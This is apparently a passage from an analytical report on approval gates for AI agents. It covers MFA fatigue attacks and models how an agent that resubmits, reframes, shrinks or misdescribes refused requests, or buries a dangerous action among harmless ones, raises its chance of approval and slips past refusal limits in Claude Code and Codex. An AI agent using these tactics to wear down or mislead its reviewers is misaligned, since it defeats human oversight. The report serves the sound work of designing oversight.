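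According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), an attacker repeatedly tried to log in to a contractor's account. The approval requests blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. Once logged in, the attacker reached several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions on tools including Slack. The attacker then posted a message to the whole company, downloaded some internal messages, and accessed information about invoices. Four days after disclosing the breach, Uber had found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or the databases that hold their sensitive details.

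Uber does not say how many requests the contractor received, over what period, whether the contractor refused or ignored the earlier ones, or why the contractor finally accepted one. HALOCK's *Uber Is Taken for a Ride by a Hacker Again* reports that the attacker gave a different account of the password, claiming to have got it by texting an employee while posing as the company's IT department. The breach shows that a person who does not accept a request at first may accept the same one later, but it doesn't show that fatigue was the reason.

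Uber believed the attacker was linked to Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts, describes the same method in other attacks. Attackers flooded employees with login prompts until they said yes, sometimes late at night. In a few cases the attackers also posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve. Some attackers instead paid insiders to approve login requests.

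The board gives no success rate. It contacted 12 companies, all of which had already disclosed an attack, and only six took part. Its review is good evidence of which methods have worked, but not of how often they fail.

### How common are these attacks?

Microsoft counted about 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts a day between July 2022 and June 2023. The tenfold increase described in its announcement was in password attacks, although the heading above the 6,000 figure refers to a tenfold increase in MFA fatigue attacks. Password attacks averaged 4,000 a second, or nearly 58,000 for every MFA fatigue attempt.

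More recent figures also suggest that these attacks are a tiny share of all identity attacks. Microsoft (2025) reports that attacks on MFA made up 0.0033% (about 1 in 30,000) of the attacks on user identities that it detected from April to June 2025, while attempts to guess passwords made up more than 97%. An attacker can guess passwords with little effort, but usually needs a correct one to send even one approval prompt.

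Repeated prompts are more common in attacks that manipulate people. The security company DomainTools cites Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found prompt bombing in 14% of such incidents. The two percentages don't conflict, because Microsoft's total includes a vast number of failed password guesses.

Attackers can also get past the approval step by luring the victim to a fake site that passes the login on to the real one and steals the resulting session. Microsoft detected about 72 of these attacks for every attack on MFA. It also detected about 730 cases in which malware stole the token that keeps a user logged in. These counts don't show which method succeeds most often, but they suggest that attackers bypass the approver more often than they wear the approver down.

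An approval step can still be worth having even if some determined attackers get past it. Microsoft says that modern MFA reduces the risk of a compromised account by more than 99%, though the company sells MFA products and the figure covers all kinds of MFA, including kinds with no approve button.

The only available figure for how often people accept comes from *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022). Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, writes that about 1% of users accept an approval request on the first try when they don't have to copy anything from the login screen. An attacker with the passwords of 100 employees could therefore expect about one acceptance without asking anyone twice.

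The attack can't have worn those users down, because they had received only one prompt. Weinert doesn't explain how Microsoft measured the 1%, and gives no rate for later prompts. The figure is therefore a rough baseline for a login attack, but it can't show how much repetition raises the approval rate.

### Why people accept

CISA suggests that people may accept a login they didn't start because they press the wrong button, want the notifications to stop, or assume that one of the requests is genuine. Habit is another likely reason, since people who approve real logins every day may tap before they think. With a false explanation, by contrast, the person reads the request, thinks about it and approves it on purpose.

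Repetition contributes to these causes in different ways. Copying a number from the login screen, a method called *number matching*, prevents only some of them.

| Why the owner accepts | What repetition adds | Does number matching help? |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | A stronger wish to make the prompts stop | Yes, because the owner doesn't have the number |
| Slip or confusion | More chances to make a mistake | Yes, in nearly all cases |
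| Habit | Little, since the habit comes from earlier genuine logins | Yes, because a tap is no longer enough |
| False explanation from "support staff" | A visible problem that the caller can offer to fix | No, if the attacker passes on the number |
| Payment | Nothing | No, for the same reason |

No published figures show how many acceptances each cause explains. The 1% who accept a first prompt must be acting from habit, confusion, a slip or a false explanation. Late-night prompts could work because they annoy people or because a half-asleep person is more likely to press the wrong button.

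Annoyance is powerful here because refusing one prompt doesn't prevent the next, while accepting one gives the attacker what they want and ends the notifications. The owner could also end them by changing the password, as Weinert points out, but someone woken at two in the morning may not think of that. Many apps use a milder version of the same pressure when they ask for a permission and offer "not now" as the only way to refuse, so the user can postpone the question but can settle it only by agreeing.

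### Number matching

With number matching, the login screen shows a two-digit number that the user has to type into the app on their phone. In an attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the account owner can't approve the request by reflex or to stop the prompts. A random guess would succeed about once in a hundred tries.

The method also usually protects an owner who happens to be logging in when the attacker's prompt arrives. Each login attempt produces its own number, so the one on the owner's screen will almost never match the attacker's request. CISA concludes that sending many prompts stops being effective, because later prompts are as useless to the attacker as the first.

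Risky Biz News reports that attackers posing as IT staff have defeated number matching in some attacks. Such an attacker can contact the owner and give them the number along with a reason to type it. The Cyber Safety Review Board also warns that number matching doesn't protect against phishing, in which the victim believes they are logging in to a real site and so expects to approve something.

Weinert says that combining number matching with a notice showing which app the login was for and where it came from "eliminated" MFA fatigue attacks in studies of Microsoft's customers. This is the strongest published claim about number matching, but Weinert gives no numbers. It's unclear how many customers took part, how long the studies lasted, or whether attackers stopped trying or only stopped succeeding. The studies also can't separate the effect of number matching from that of the notice.

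The number probably accounted for most of the effect. A notice helps only people who read it, and an attacker can sometimes make it look right. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers chose internet connections near their targets to avoid alarms about logins from unlikely places. The same trick would put a plausible location in the notice.

Microsoft made number matching standard for approval notifications in its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*. Verizon's figure of 14% shows that prompt bombing had not disappeared by 2025. Many organisations may still have been using prompts without number matching, so the figure doesn't show that number matching had failed.

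The board and CISA both prefer a stronger method, in which the user's device proves their identity cryptographically. An attacker elsewhere then cannot send the user approval requests.

Number matching would not transfer easily to an approval gate for agents. It works because the rightful user and the attacker are looking at different screens, whereas an agent's reviewer usually has the request and any code on the same screen. Copying the code would show only that the reviewer had looked at it. This step would prevent some accidental clicks but wouldn't require the reviewer to understand the command.

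A closer equivalent would make the reviewer supply a fact about the action before seeing the agent's version. For example, a user might have to type the address a file should go to, and the program would send the file only if the agent had chosen the same address. This would catch a file addressed to a stranger, whatever the agent said about it. It would not have caught the raw invoice rows in `report.csv`, because the recipient was correct and the problem was the contents. It would also be far too slow to use for every command in a session.

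### When the request changes

An attacker who sends repeated login prompts can reframe the request but can't change it. For example, after an employee ignores five notifications, the attacker might send a message posing as the help desk, with a new reason to approve the same login. An AI agent can also reframe a request, but it can change what it asks for too.

One way to ask again after a refusal is to ask for less. Psychologists call making a large request, being refused, and then making a smaller one the *door-in-the-face* technique. People can be more willing to agree to the smaller request than if they had heard it alone. A common explanation is that the smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. Another is that the smaller request seems modest next to the first.

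Suppose an agent asks for full control of a customer database, the user refuses, and the agent then asks to copy a single table. The second request may be a proper revision that meets the user's objection, or the table may hold the only data an attacker wanted. In either case, the user should ask whether they would have approved the second request if it had come first, because comparing it with the refused one only shows that it is less bad.

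The effect may be weaker with software. In experiments on the technique, one person typically asks another for a favour, such as some of their time, and the other feels pressure to agree partly because they don't want to seem unhelpful. Someone who refuses a program's request has less reason to feel guilty. But a small request would still seem smaller after a large one, and the user would still want to get the work done.

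People also tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. If an agent describes a database as a "test copy" in four successive requests, the description may begin to feel like an established fact, even though the later requests added no evidence. The classic experiments use short factual statements that people have little reason to check. A reviewer who looks up which database it is should be much less affected.

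These effects concern requests that stay the same or get smaller. A language model can also produce a new argument each time that responds to the latest objection. The best evidence that such arguments might work comes from people who were right to begin with. Physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues sometimes gave up a correct answer for a model's wrong one, and the agent in the AI Security Institute incident made a student doubt his accurate warning.

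Neither case measures what happens when an agent resubmits a refused request. The physicians had given their own answer but hadn't refused anything, and the model didn't reply to their reasons. The student wasn't the one deciding. To measure the effect of rewording, an experiment would have to show some reviewers the refused request again unchanged and others the same action with a new explanation, then compare the two groups' approval rates.

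### Why an agent's reviewer is in a weaker position

The owner of an account knows whether they are trying to log in, so if they stop to think, they will nearly always get the answer right without technical knowledge. The reviewer of an agent's command may think hard and still not know what the command does.

The available figures fit this difference. About 1% of Microsoft's users accepted a first login prompt, while the people in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands the first time they saw one. The comparison is rough, because an unexpected login prompt is suspicious in itself and the account owner loses nothing by ignoring it, while Anthropic's testers expected prompts and had to answer them to continue. But agent requests in ordinary work differ from login prompts in the same ways, since prompts are normal there and leaving one unanswered holds up the task.

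An agent's reviewer is in some respects better off than an account owner worn down by a flood of prompts. A user who is tired of requests can stop the agent, and in Claude Code a refusal without a comment normally ends the agent's turn, so the requests can't continue in the same way unless the user sends it back to work. An approval also tends to grant less access. The Uber attacker needed only one acceptance to start moving through the company's systems, whereas approving an agent's command usually permits only that command. The main exceptions are scripts and "don't ask again" answers.

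Repeated login prompts are also easier to recognise as an attack than repeated requests from an agent. When an account owner refuses a login they didn't start, someone else probably has their password, so CISA advises organisations to investigate refused prompts. A reviewer who refuses an agent's request is usually just correcting it, and most agents that ask again are trying to finish the job. A second request that arrives an hour later among dozens of others is also harder to notice than a flood of notifications.

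The greatest disadvantage for an agent's reviewer is that the agent often writes the description in the approval prompt. A misleading explanation therefore takes the agent no extra effort and appears where the reviewer expects to find the facts. The company that runs a login service designs its login prompt, so an attacker who wants to add a false story has to phone or message the account owner separately, which takes effort and gives the owner another chance to become suspicious.

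## How much does each further attempt add to the chance of approval?

How much each further attempt adds depends on how often the reviewer errs on a single request and on whether a refused request is judged afresh the next time. If a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous request 11% of the time and judges every attempt afresh, an agent has a 30% chance of success with three attempts and a 90% chance with twenty. If the reviewer always gives the same request the same answer, asking again adds nothing until the agent changes something. At a European bank where staff could edit a rejected loan application and resubmit it immediately, roughly one further attempt in eleven succeeded. Loans that needed more attempts also defaulted more often.

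### The basic formula

Let *q* be the probability that a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous request, which is one minus the catch rate. The reviewer then refuses a single attempt with probability 1 − *q*. If the reviews are independent, so that an earlier refusal has no influence on a later decision, the reviewer refuses *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The agent succeeds in every other case, so

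chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic reviewer let through 11% of the dangerous commands (*q* = 0.11), and the human testers let through 86.4% (*q* = 0.864).

Against a reviewer with a *q* of 0.11, the agent's first attempt has an 11% chance of approval. The second attempt adds 9.8 percentage points and the third adds 8.7. Because these gains shrink slowly, the total chance of approval reaches about 50% after six attempts and 90% after twenty.

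With a reviewer whose *q* is 0.864, the first attempt has an 86% chance of approval. A second raises the chance to 98%, so all later attempts together can add only about 2 points. Resubmission can add at most the reviewer's catch rate to the chance of approval, which is 14 points here and 89 points for the automatic reviewer. Defences against resubmission therefore do little for a reviewer who misses most dangers the first time.

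Persistence also helps the agent little against a reviewer who almost never errs. With a *q* of 0.001, twenty attempts give the agent only a 2% chance of approval, and it would need nearly 700 for a 50% chance. Persistence helps most against reviewers between these extremes, who catch most dangerous requests but make mistakes often enough that an agent can keep resubmitting until they make one.

### When attempts are not independent

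The 11% is an average over many commands, and some are easier to recognise as dangerous than others. Suppose the reviewer always refuses half of them and approves the other half with probability 0.22 on each attempt. The average is still 11%, but the chance of success after *n* attempts is now ½(1 − 0.78ⁿ). That is 26% after three attempts and about 50% after twenty, and further attempts can't raise it above 50% because half of the commands never pass.

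In this example, each refusal makes it more likely that the command is one of the hopeless ones. The next attempt has a 9.6% chance of success after one refusal, 4.9% after five and 1.7% after ten, even though the reviewer is no stricter. A falling success rate in the records therefore doesn't prove that reviewers remember what they refused.

The same holds more generally. If requests differ in how easily they pass and nothing changes between attempts, the basic formula with the average *q* gives too high a result for any number of attempts above one. (The reason is that (1 − *q*)ⁿ is a convex function of *q*, so its average over many requests is at least as large as its value at the average *q*.)

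In the extreme case, a reviewer always gives the same answer to the same command. If an automatic reviewer approved the same 11% of dangerous commands every time and refused the rest, twenty identical attempts would succeed no more often than one. Anthropic's results fit this case as well as they fit independent decisions, because each reviewer judged each command only once. The 14% of testers who refused might also have refused again.

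Some evidence suggests that AI models judge identical requests consistently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) scored the risk of the same 125 agent actions in three runs, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a model for the ambiguous ones. A summary measure of the errors varied only between 0.372 and 0.378. Such a measure can miss changes that cancel out, but it would probably have shown large random swings. If automatic reviewers in products behave the same way, an agent will gain more from altering a refused request than from repeating it.

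To allow for changes between attempts, let *q*₁ be the chance of approval on the first attempt, *q*₂ the chance on the second if the reviewer refused the first, and so on. Then

chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ)

A reviewer who remembers earlier attempts is less likely to approve later ones. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of repeats and refuses those without further thought. Each later attempt then has a 2.2% chance of approval instead of 11%, and the chance of at least one approval in twenty attempts falls from 90% to 42%. But a reviewer who refuses whatever looks familiar will also refuse revisions that meet the original objection.

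Fatigue raises the chance of approval on later attempts, and so do refusals that tell the agent what to change. Suppose each refusal raises the chance of approval on the next attempt by five percentage points. The chance of success is then 41% over three attempts and almost certain over twenty. Withholding the reasons for refusals would keep this information from harmful agents, but also from honest ones. The customer-service agents that Sankar and colleagues tested corrected more of their refused actions when they were given a reason.

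| Assumption | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt gets an independent judgment | 11% | 30% | 90% |
| Half of dangerous requests never pass | 11% | 26% | 50% |
| The reviewer recognises and refuses 80% of repeats | 11% | 15% | 42% |
| The same request always gets the same answer | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Each refusal raises the next chance by five points | 11% | 41% | Over 99% |

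The 80% and the five points are invented for illustration. A reviewer's error rate on a single attempt is a poor guide to how much persistence helps the agent. All five reviewers in the table have a *q* of 0.11 on the first attempt, but the agent's chance of success within twenty attempts ranges from 11% to nearly 100%.

### A simulation of an overloaded reviewer

Turan's main experiment gives fatigue a specific form. The simulated reviewer's reliability *r* is the probability of catching a dangerous request. It depends on *ℓ*, the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and on *C*, the number they can handle before their attention suffers:

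*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

The reviewer catches every danger until the number of requests exceeds their capacity, *C*. Each further request lowers the share of dangers they catch by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 50% of dangers at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan labelled 42 of the 125 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. The fixed rules gave risk scores to clear cases, and the AI model scored ambiguous ones. Actions at or above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran unchecked. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was tired.

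With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% got through.

Averaged over a whole session in which actions arrive in random order, the formula implies that a reviewer who handles 80 of the 125 actions (64%) catches about 65% of the dangerous ones among those 80. A reviewer who handles all 125 catches about 48%. The 45 additional actions have the lowest risk scores, and reviewing them leaves less attention for the more dangerous ones.

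The result therefore depends on the risk scores as well as fatigue. If the scores were no better than chance, sending everything to the reviewer would be the safest setting, because even a tired reviewer who catches one danger in five is safer than no reviewer.

Turan stresses that the fatigue curve is assumed rather than measured, and that the result follows directly from it. The curve also assumes better reviewers than Anthropic's testers, who caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, less than Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. If we scale the curve down to start at 17%, the same setting is still the safest, but its advantage shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than three. For reviewers as weak as those testers, finding a better reviewer would matter much more than choosing the right number of prompts.

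The labels are another weakness. They are one person's judgments, and Turan thought most of the "dangerous" actions needed approval, not blocking. A reviewer who approves such an action has not necessarily made a mistake.

The same simulation covers an attacker who hides one malicious action behind harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the attacker has a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless actions. Lowering that share to 26% slows the attack but does not prevent it. The chance of approval stays at zero until there are about 100 harmless actions, then climbs to about 80% by 250.

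Resubmission works faster than filler in this model because every attempt both tires the reviewer and gives the agent another chance. If a reviewer who has just reached capacity gets nine harmless requests and then a dangerous one, the dangerous request has a 20% chance of approval. If the agent instead submits the dangerous request up to ten times, the chance of approval is 69%, provided the reviewer never notices the repetition. A real reviewer probably would notice ten identical requests in a row, so 69% is an upper limit under Turan's assumptions.

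### Loan officers who tried again

Organisations rarely record both every refused attempt and how the approved cases turned out, but one large European bank did. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made to the bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered details such as the customer's income, costs, assets and debts, and a program returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The program rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. The officer could not overrule a rejection, but could change the figures and ask for a new rating.

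The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. A separate risk-management system stored all 442,255 attempts, but the officers generally did not know this. Officers earned bonuses for the volume of loans they made and lost nothing if a customer defaulted.

In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 without lowering the officers' targets. Applications first rated 12 passed before the change and failed after it, so they show how a rejection affected the officers' behaviour. The average number of attempts on these applications rose from 1.93 to 2.76. For applications first rated 11, which passed both before and after the change, the average rose only from 1.81 to 1.93.

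About 16% of the applications that failed on the first attempt had passed by the last. The study's figures imply that officers made about 60,500 further attempts on some 35,400 failed applications, and that about 5,600 of these eventually passed, or about one for every 11 further attempts. Officers chose which applications to pursue, and the success rate would probably have been lower if they had persisted with all of them.

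The program rated applications by fixed rules, so fatigue was not a factor. Officers succeeded by changing the data they entered, and the immediate results showed them which changes worked. In one case from May 2009, an officer applied for a €4,000 loan for a customer with debts of €23,000, and the application fell one grade short. Raising the entered monthly income by €50 made no difference. Lowering the entered debts to €10,000 brought the application up to the cut-off. The officer then tried €19,000, which failed, returned to €10,000 and booked the loan. All five attempts took 13 minutes.

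Some changes were honest, since officers also had to correct typing errors and fill in missing information. But the number of attempts predicted which customers would default, and Berg and colleagues reasoned that it should not have done so if officers were only correcting errors. The table covers loans made after the bank tightened the cut-off.

| Loans | Defaulted within a year after one or two attempts | Defaulted within a year after more than two attempts |
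|---|---|---|
| All | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Rated 11, just good enough to pass | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Under the old cut-off, the difference was larger among loans that barely passed, at 7.09% against 12.15%. Among loans with better ratings, the number of attempts made no significant difference. Manipulation would produce this pattern, because officers had most to gain from changing the figures when an application was about to fail.

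Two other findings support this. Default was more common when officers made their attempts in quick succession, which left little time to check anything with the customer. It was also more common when they had lowered the customer's reported debts or costs, which they could do by leaving items out, whereas adding income or assets would have required documents.

Customers whose applications took several attempts may also have differed in ways the rating did not capture, such as having more complicated finances. Comparing loans with the same final rating removes only some of these differences. About nine in ten of the loans that just met the cutoff with more than two attempts did not default within a year, so in many cases the repeated attempts did no visible harm. Berg and colleagues reached the same main conclusion in the journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models,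 and Default Rates* (2020).

The loan officers were in much the same position as an agent at an approval gate. They had a strong incentive to complete the task, they learned the decision at once, and they wrote the description the decision depended on. The bank's program had no access to the customer's real debts. A human reviewer can do better by inspecting the command or file itself, but one who relies on the agent's explanation has no more protection against a false description than the program had.

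### Repeat filings at the US patent office

Patent examiners are human reviewers who can never refuse for good. When an examiner at the US patent office issues a "final rejection", the applicant can restart the process by filing again, as often as they like. Repeat filings made up 11% of applications in 1980 and 40% in 2012, according to Frakes and Wasserman, in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*

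Lemley and Moore (2003), in *Ending Abuse of Patent Continuations*, argue that applicants can wear examiners down through repeated resubmission, mostly because of examiners' incentives rather than tiredness. Examiners got credit for their first response to an application and for closing the case. Only granting the patent would close a determined applicant's case, so an examiner with a heavy caseload had good reason to give in.

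Their evidence for this is indirect. Of the 2.2 million patents issued from 1976 to 2000, 23% came from repeat applications, but these made up 52% of the patents that ended up in court. This does not show that examiners granted patents they should have refused. Weak patents might attract more lawsuits, but companies also sue over their most valuable patents, which they have the most reason to keep applying for.

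Applicants also file many repeat applications for reasons other than changing an examiner's mind. Some correct a badly drafted claim, and others accept the patent on offer while asking for a broader one. The inventor Jerome Lemelson kept applications open for decades and rewrote them to cover technology that other people had since developed. One of his patents drew on 21 earlier applications and took more than 44 years.

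Lemley and Moore found little sign that examiners benefit from remembering the earlier application. Repeat applications took an average of 1.86 years to become patents, compared with 1.96 years for original ones. But this is weak evidence about memory, because examiners spent only about 18 hours in total on an application. Most of those years were waiting time, so remembering the earlier application could not have shortened them much.

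Carley and Hegde, in *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, followed 2.15 million patent applications from 1996 to mid-2013 and found that 55.8% became patents without using continuations, a type of repeat filing, to create related applications. Lemley and Moore cite an earlier estimate that more than 85% of applications led to a patent once repeat filings were included. The gap of about 30 points doesn't measure the effect of persistence, because the two studies cover different periods and count differently, and because applicants tend to persist with the inventions they expect to get through.

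The overall grant rate, which Crouch (2026) puts at about 75% in *The Real-Time View*, is also a poor guide to quality unless we know how many applications deserved a patent. The same is true of the approval rate for an agent's requests.

Frakes and Wasserman offer a stronger test, using data on all 4.7 million applications from about two decades. They reasoned that if the office grants patents to avoid repeat filings, it should do so mainly when it is short of resources and in fields where applicants usually file again. So they compared 37 fields of technology before and after the office's finances worsened in the mid-1990s. Fields with many repeat filings included software and medical devices, while those with few included furniture and clothing.

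In the early 1990s, grant rates in fields with many repeat filings and fields with few moved together. Between 1994 and 1995, as the strain began, the rate in fields with many repeat filings rose by about 11 percentage points relative to the other fields. By 2008 the difference had grown to about 16 points. The average grant rate over the whole period was about 70%, so these are large changes.

Repeat filings in these fields fell relative to the others while the grant rate rose. We would expect this if the office was granting patents earlier to avoid seeing the applications again. By the basic formula, more frequent refiling by software applicants would also have led more of them to succeed eventually, even with examiners as strict as before, but the relative fall in repeat filings counts against that explanation.

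Frakes and Wasserman also tested several other explanations:

- Legal changes in the 1990s made it easier to patent software and business methods. The result held when they left out the fields affected.
- Applications in fields with many repeat filings might have improved. The result held when they adjusted for how often later patents cited the granted ones, a rough sign of quality.
- The office earns fees from the patents it grants, so it might have been raising money. They found that effect too, but it did not account for the one linked to repeat filings.

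They acknowledge that a study of this kind can't fully prove cause and effect. They also inferred from the pattern of grants that the additional patents were of doubtful quality, without examining whether each invention deserved protection. The pressure they describe acts on the whole office through its backlog, so the study can't show whether individual examiners gave in because they were tired.

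In 2007 the office tried to limit repeat filings. A court blocked the rule just before it was due to take effect, and the office withdrew it in 2009, so nobody learned whether a limit would have made examiners stricter.

The formula treats the chance of approval on the first attempt as fixed, but the patent evidence shows that a reviewer who expects a refusal to bring more work may approve sooner. A user who has learned that refusing an agent's command leads to another prompt a minute later has a similar reason to approve the first prompt. Some of the effect of persistence would then appear in the records as ordinary first-time approvals, which a count of resubmissions would miss.

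## Do limits on repeated requests work?

A limit on refusals can stop an agent that keeps asking, but it leaves a persistent agent a fair chance of success. Claude Code and Codex both step in after three refusals in a row. An automatic reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous requests and judges each attempt independently has a 30% chance of approving one within three attempts. After three refusals, Claude Code hands the decision to a person, who may be a much worse judge. Both products also count refusals without checking whether the agent keeps asking for the same thing. Neither company's published evaluations report how many runs reached a limit or how many dangerous actions the limits prevented.

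### The limits in Claude Code and Codex

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Wider count | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens at the limit | The user decides | The turn stops |

Users can't change the Claude Code figures, which come from the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's manual for the product as of late November 2026. The Codex figures come from OpenAI's manual as of May 2026. A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.

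Each product uses two counts because neither is enough alone. Three refusals in a row are an early sign that an agent is stuck or determined, but a single approval resets that count to zero. An agent that does ordinary work between its attempts could therefore collect many refusals without ever getting three in a row, so the wider count covers that case. The wider count alone would react too slowly, since an agent in Claude Code could try the same thing 20 times before anything happened.

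The two wider counts cover different spans. Claude Code's runs for the whole session and resets only when it reaches 20, so it includes refusals however far apart they are. Mistaken refusals therefore add up too. Anthropic measured a false refusal rate of 0.4% in March 2026, and at that rate an honest agent would reach 20 after about 5,000 actions. Codex counts only refusals in the last 50 reviews, which avoids this problem in long jobs, but a long turn can then contain far more than ten refusals if they are spread out.

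Mistaken refusals cluster, so three in a row happen more often than they would if each mistake were independent. With independent mistakes, a 0.4% error rate would produce such a run about once in 16 million actions. But a reviewer that hasn't been told that a server belongs to the user's company may refuse every attempt to use it. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks this kind of information.

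Both products try to count only the reviewer's actual judgements toward their limits. Claude Code doesn't count a block caused by a separate safety check rejecting the reviewer's own request. Counting timeouts as refusals could let a slow server end a job, so Codex reports them separately and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

These limits apply to automatic reviewers. A person who answers each prompt has to notice for themselves that an agent keeps coming back.

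### How much a limit can prevent

A lower limit stops more agents, both harmful and honest. The table shows the trade-off for an automatic reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's did in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The figures for honest agents are based on a guess that each new attempt after a refusal has a 50% chance of approval, though Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

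| Refusals that trigger the limit | Refused honest tasks that reach the limit | Chance of approving a dangerous request, every attempt judged afresh | Same, if the reviewer recognises and refuses 80% of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 21% | 13% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 69% | 27% |
| 20 | Under 0.001% | 90% | 42% |

A limit of three attempts looks like a sensible compromise. A limit of two would stop twice as many honest tasks and lower the chance of a dangerous approval by only nine percentage points. An agent allowed 20 attempts will probably get a dangerous request approved, unless the reviewer recognises repeats.

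If the reviewer always gives the same request the same answer, the limit matters only for requests that the agent has changed.

A single refusal doesn't trigger the limit, so the agent can carry on. This also affects how to read OpenAI's test results. In one test of whole sequences of actions, Trębacz and colleagues checked whether the reviewer would refuse any action in the sequence, and they report a score of 96.1%. That score shows how often the reviewer would have interrupted a sequence, not how often it would have prevented the harm.

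### Handing the decision to a person

When Claude Code reaches its limit, it pauses automatic review and goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, automatic review resumes.

Asking the user to decide after repeated refusals may undo much of the protection. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer had refused, or 85%. If an agent makes three attempts at a dangerous action and the run stops after the third refusal, as in Codex, the total chance of approval is 30%. If the request instead goes to a user who approves as often as the testers did, the total chance rises to about 90%.

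The testers, however, saw the dangerous command among routine prompts, with nothing to mark it. A user might take more care over a request that arrives after three automatic refusals. Such requests should be rare. According to Anthropic, the automatic reviewer refused at least one request in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, so an even smaller share can have reached the limit.

Making prompts rare may not be enough, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Clearly marking repeated requests might help more, especially if the prompt listed the earlier attempts and the rule each one had broken. In most sessions the automatic reviewer already gives the agent the name of that rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and many users would learn more from the name than from the command. Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans than commands,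 perhaps partly because plans are easier to understand.

False alarms would undermine this. If most handovers happen because the reviewer doesn't know the company's systems, users will learn that a handover usually doesn't indicate a real problem, much as browser users learned to click through certificate warnings. The user may also have lost track of the work. Anthropic recommends automatic review for tasks that run for hours, and someone who returns to a prompt after a break has to work out why the agent requested the action.

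The evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their automatic reviewers don't test how people respond to a rare, marked handover. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing the same dangerous command to some people as an ordinary prompt and to others after a notice of three refusals, then doing the same with harmless commands that the reviewer had refused by mistake. The harmless commands matter because a frightening notice might just make people refuse everything.

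In Codex, a user who disagrees with a refusal can open a list of up to ten recent refusals and approve one. According to OpenAI, the approval covers a single retry of that exact action, and the automatic reviewer checks it again. The reviewer sees that the user has approved the action but can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. Finding the refused action takes the user more effort than clicking "yes" on a prompt that is blocking the work.

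Claude Code also has some refusals that are hard to overrule. For example, its automatic reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to switch out of automatic review or run the command themselves.

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code ended unattended runs when they reached the limit. By November, it still blocked the refused action but let the agent keep working. This avoids losing a night's work over a few mistaken refusals, but the limit no longer caps the number of attempts, so the safeguard depends on the reviewer judging every attempt correctly. The change matters only for unattended runs that use automatic review. By default, recent versions start unattended runs in a mode that refuses any action needing approval unless someone has approved it in advance.

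### Recognising the same request

A limit on consecutive refusals can be triggered by three unrelated actions, and it can miss three attempts at the same forbidden result if they are far apart. A limit on attempts at the same result would be more precise, but the program would have to recognise when two different requests would lead to that result.

Repeated requests are easier to limit on phones than with AI agents. Since Android 11, an app cannot prompt again for a permission that the user has refused twice. The system recognises the repeat because each permission, such as access to the camera, has a fixed name. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to wait six months after a refusal before asking again for consent to the same purpose. A purpose is vaguer than a named permission, since a site can describe the same purpose in several ways.

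An agent's commands have no such fixed names. The simplest method is to compare their text, which works much better for remembering approvals than refusals. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design choices for the programs that run agents, includes the option of applying a standing permission to leave the sandbox only to the identical command. If the agent changes one character, the program prompts for approval again, and the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. Using the same method for refusals is dangerous because any small change makes a refused request look new.

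Two requests with the same text can also be for different actions. If the agent has rewritten a script since the refusal, the reviewer should judge a second request to run it afresh, even though it looks the same.

It would be better to compare requests by their effects. In the invoice example, the user refused to send `report.csv` because it contained the suppliers' raw rows. The refusal should therefore apply to any request that would send those rows outside the company, whatever the file is called and however it is sent. But someone has to choose how broadly to describe that effect. Under "Do not send this file", the agent could still send a copy with another name, but "send the auditor nothing about invoices" would also block the summary totals that the user asked for.

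Computer scientists have proved that no general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. In practice, a reviewer only has to recognise common cases. A language model can often do that, but it will sometimes miss programs that are equivalent or match ones that differ.

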